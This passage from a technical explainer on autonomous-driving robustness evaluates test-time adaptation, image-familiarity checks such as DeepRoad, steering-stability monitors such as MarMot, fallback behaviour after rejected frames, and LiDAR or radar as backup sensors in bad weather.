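Both signals are necessary. In severe noise, the position check alone, with these safeguards, recovered 20% of the path accuracy that UniAD had lost but slightly increased its collisions. Uncertainty alone reversed 19% of the increase in collisions but recovered hardly any path accuracy. Together they recovered 30% of the lost accuracy and reversed 35% of the increase in collisions.

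Fang and colleagues didn't test rain. In the most severe fog, adaptation recovered an average of 57.6% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 23.3% of the increase in collisions. In snow, the figures were 26.0% and 19.9%. These averages give each of the six planners equal weight, however little it had lost. CoIRL-AD recovered 91% of its lost path accuracy in fog, but this was a gain of about one centimetre. ST-P3, by far the weakest planner, had the largest recovery in collisions, as its rate fell from 5.38% to 3.15%. Without it, the average recovery in collisions is 16%. UniAD's rate fell from 0.32% to 0.31%, a difference of less than one collision in the roughly 6,000 validation samples.

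Testing this method on recordings also has a more basic problem. A human drove the recorded car, so the position check gives the planner information about how a competent person steered. A car that drives itself lacks that information, and the check can only detect whether it followed the planned path. If fog makes the planner choose a path half a metre too far left and the car follows it exactly, the car arrives where the plan placed it and the check finds no error.

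The closed-loop results are more modest. Fang and colleagues tested five planners on ten simulated routes with noisy images. The driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, rose for all five. Three had fewer collisions, but only one completed more routes successfully (six instead of four). Where the team tried several settings, they reported the one with the best score, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

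Adaptation took an average of 20 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor, and 47 milliseconds for UniAD. A car at 72 km/h travels 40 centimetres in 20 milliseconds and nearly a metre in 47. In the noise tests, adaptation produced no recovery during the first five frames, about two and a half seconds, so it is a poor defence against a sudden burst of spray. It also complicates approval, because the network on the road is no longer exactly the one engineers tested, and a formal guarantee for the original weights would not cover the adjusted ones.

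### Checking whether an image is familiar

Another approach leaves the network alone and tries to detect images that it can't be trusted with. *DeepRoad* includes a check of this kind. It passes each image through VGGNet, a network trained to classify objects, and extracts features that describe the content and texture. Principal component analysis, a method of summarising many measurements with a few, reduces these features to three numbers, $h(x)$. The check then calculates the average distance to the 100 closest images in a sample of 600 from the training data:

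$$d(x)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\lVert h(x)-h(x_{(k)})\rVert$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th closest training image. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system does not use the image for steering. With a threshold of 2.5, it rejected all the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones.

A false-alarm rate of 21% is far too high for a car. If a tenth of driving were in rain and the rest in sunshine, only about 35% of the rejected images would be rainy. At 20 frames per second, the check would reject about four frames a second in sunshine. Requiring many rejections in a row would remove isolated false alarms but not longer ones, such as an unusual bridge could cause for several seconds.

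The perfect result in rain was also easier to achieve than it looks, because the rainy images came from an online video filmed with a different camera on a different road, while the sunny images came from Udacity, like the training data. The check may have detected the change of camera as much as the rain. A fairer test would use the Udacity car's own camera in wet and dry weather.

The procedure also needs a batch of 600 new images to calculate the three numbers, because a single unusual image would have little influence among hundreds of training images. Collecting the batch takes 30 seconds at 20 frames per second. For use in a moving car, the calculation would have to be fixed in advance.

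A network can still steer well on an unfamiliar image. The check doesn't use the steering output, and *DeepRoad* does not report whether the rejected images had larger steering errors. A strict check would reject rain images for both Rwightman and Autumn, even though Rwightman's steering changed little on most of the artificial rain images and Autumn was far more sensitive.

### Checking whether the steering is stable

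Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two monitors that instead test the network's own output. MarMot alters each camera image according to five metamorphic relations and compares the network's outputs for the original and altered versions. If small changes that shouldn't matter produce very different steering, MarMot lowers its confidence in the network. The other monitor makes nine alterations and calculates an anomaly score from the differences.

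This method applies the logic of the DeepTest and DeepRoad experiments while the car is moving. Its advantage is that it tests the particular network in use, so a robust network could continue in rain that would stop a less robust one. But if each relation produces one altered image, the network has to run six times per frame, which is manageable for a network of DAVE-2's size but a heavy computing load for a planner with billions of weights.

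Steering can be stable and still wrong. In real rain, the unrepaired Passat network followed the wrong line but steered no more jerkily than usual. If a drop on the windscreen shifts the road edge in the original image, it also does so in every altered copy, and the outputs may all have the same error.

### What a moving car can do after a rejection

Conventional software can reject a bad input and wait for another, but a car at 72 km/h covers 20 metres every second and needs continuous steering commands. *DeepRoad* suggests advising the driver to take control. However, a driver who has stopped watching may need several seconds to respond, and drivers would learn to ignore the warning if false alarms were frequent.

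Holding the steering wheel still is safe only briefly. If a car enters a bend with a radius of 400 metres with its wheel straight and 85 centimetres to spare, it crosses the lane line after 26 metres, or 1.3 seconds. Braking to a stop at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes 67 metres and 6.7 seconds, so something still has to steer the car while it slows.

When an image is rejected, a path planner has an advantage over a network like DAVE-2 because the car can keep following the last accepted plan while it brakes. At a steady 72 km/h, a three-second plan covers 60 metres and a four-second plan covers 80, so the longer plan would be enough for the car to stop. This works best when the view deteriorates suddenly. If the rain has been getting heavier for a minute, the last accepted image is hardly better than the first rejected one, and the plan based on it may already be wrong. The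 old plan also doesn't account for a pedestrian who has stepped out since.

Slowing down while continuing to use the network is often better than stopping. It gives the network and the driver more time to correct an error before the car leaves its lane. Stopping in a traffic lane in heavy rain is dangerous because drivers behind may not see the car in time.

The monitor's threshold should therefore depend on what the car does when the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers can set the threshold low if the car only slows by 10 km/h, since a false alarm then does little harm, but stopping the car needs much stronger evidence because an unnecessary stop can cause a crash.

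### Adding LiDAR or radar

Another sensor could supply the road's shape when the camera can't. The Estonian experiments on steering offer only indirect support for this, because they replaced the camera instead of adding to it and did not measure the effect of rain.

Weather also affects LiDAR. On the Passat's street, Lambertenghi and colleagues imitated fog by removing laser returns, with more removed at greater distances. The LiDAR system kept an average of 77% of its usual detections on recordings, but the car collided at all three fog severities. A camera and a LiDAR may therefore fail in the same fog, in which case the second sensor adds less protection than it would if their failures were unrelated.

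Radar uses much longer waves, which pass through rain and fog more easily. It detects vehicles well but cannot detect lane paint, so it is likely to help more with braking than with steering.

An end-to-end network won't necessarily use an extra sensor. In the two-cue example, let cue *a* come from the camera and cue *b* from LiDAR. If both are reliable in every training example, nothing in the training data favors the sensor that copes better with rain, and the network may depend almost entirely on the camera. Engineers would still have to train for bad weather by including examples in which the camera image is damaged but the LiDAR works.
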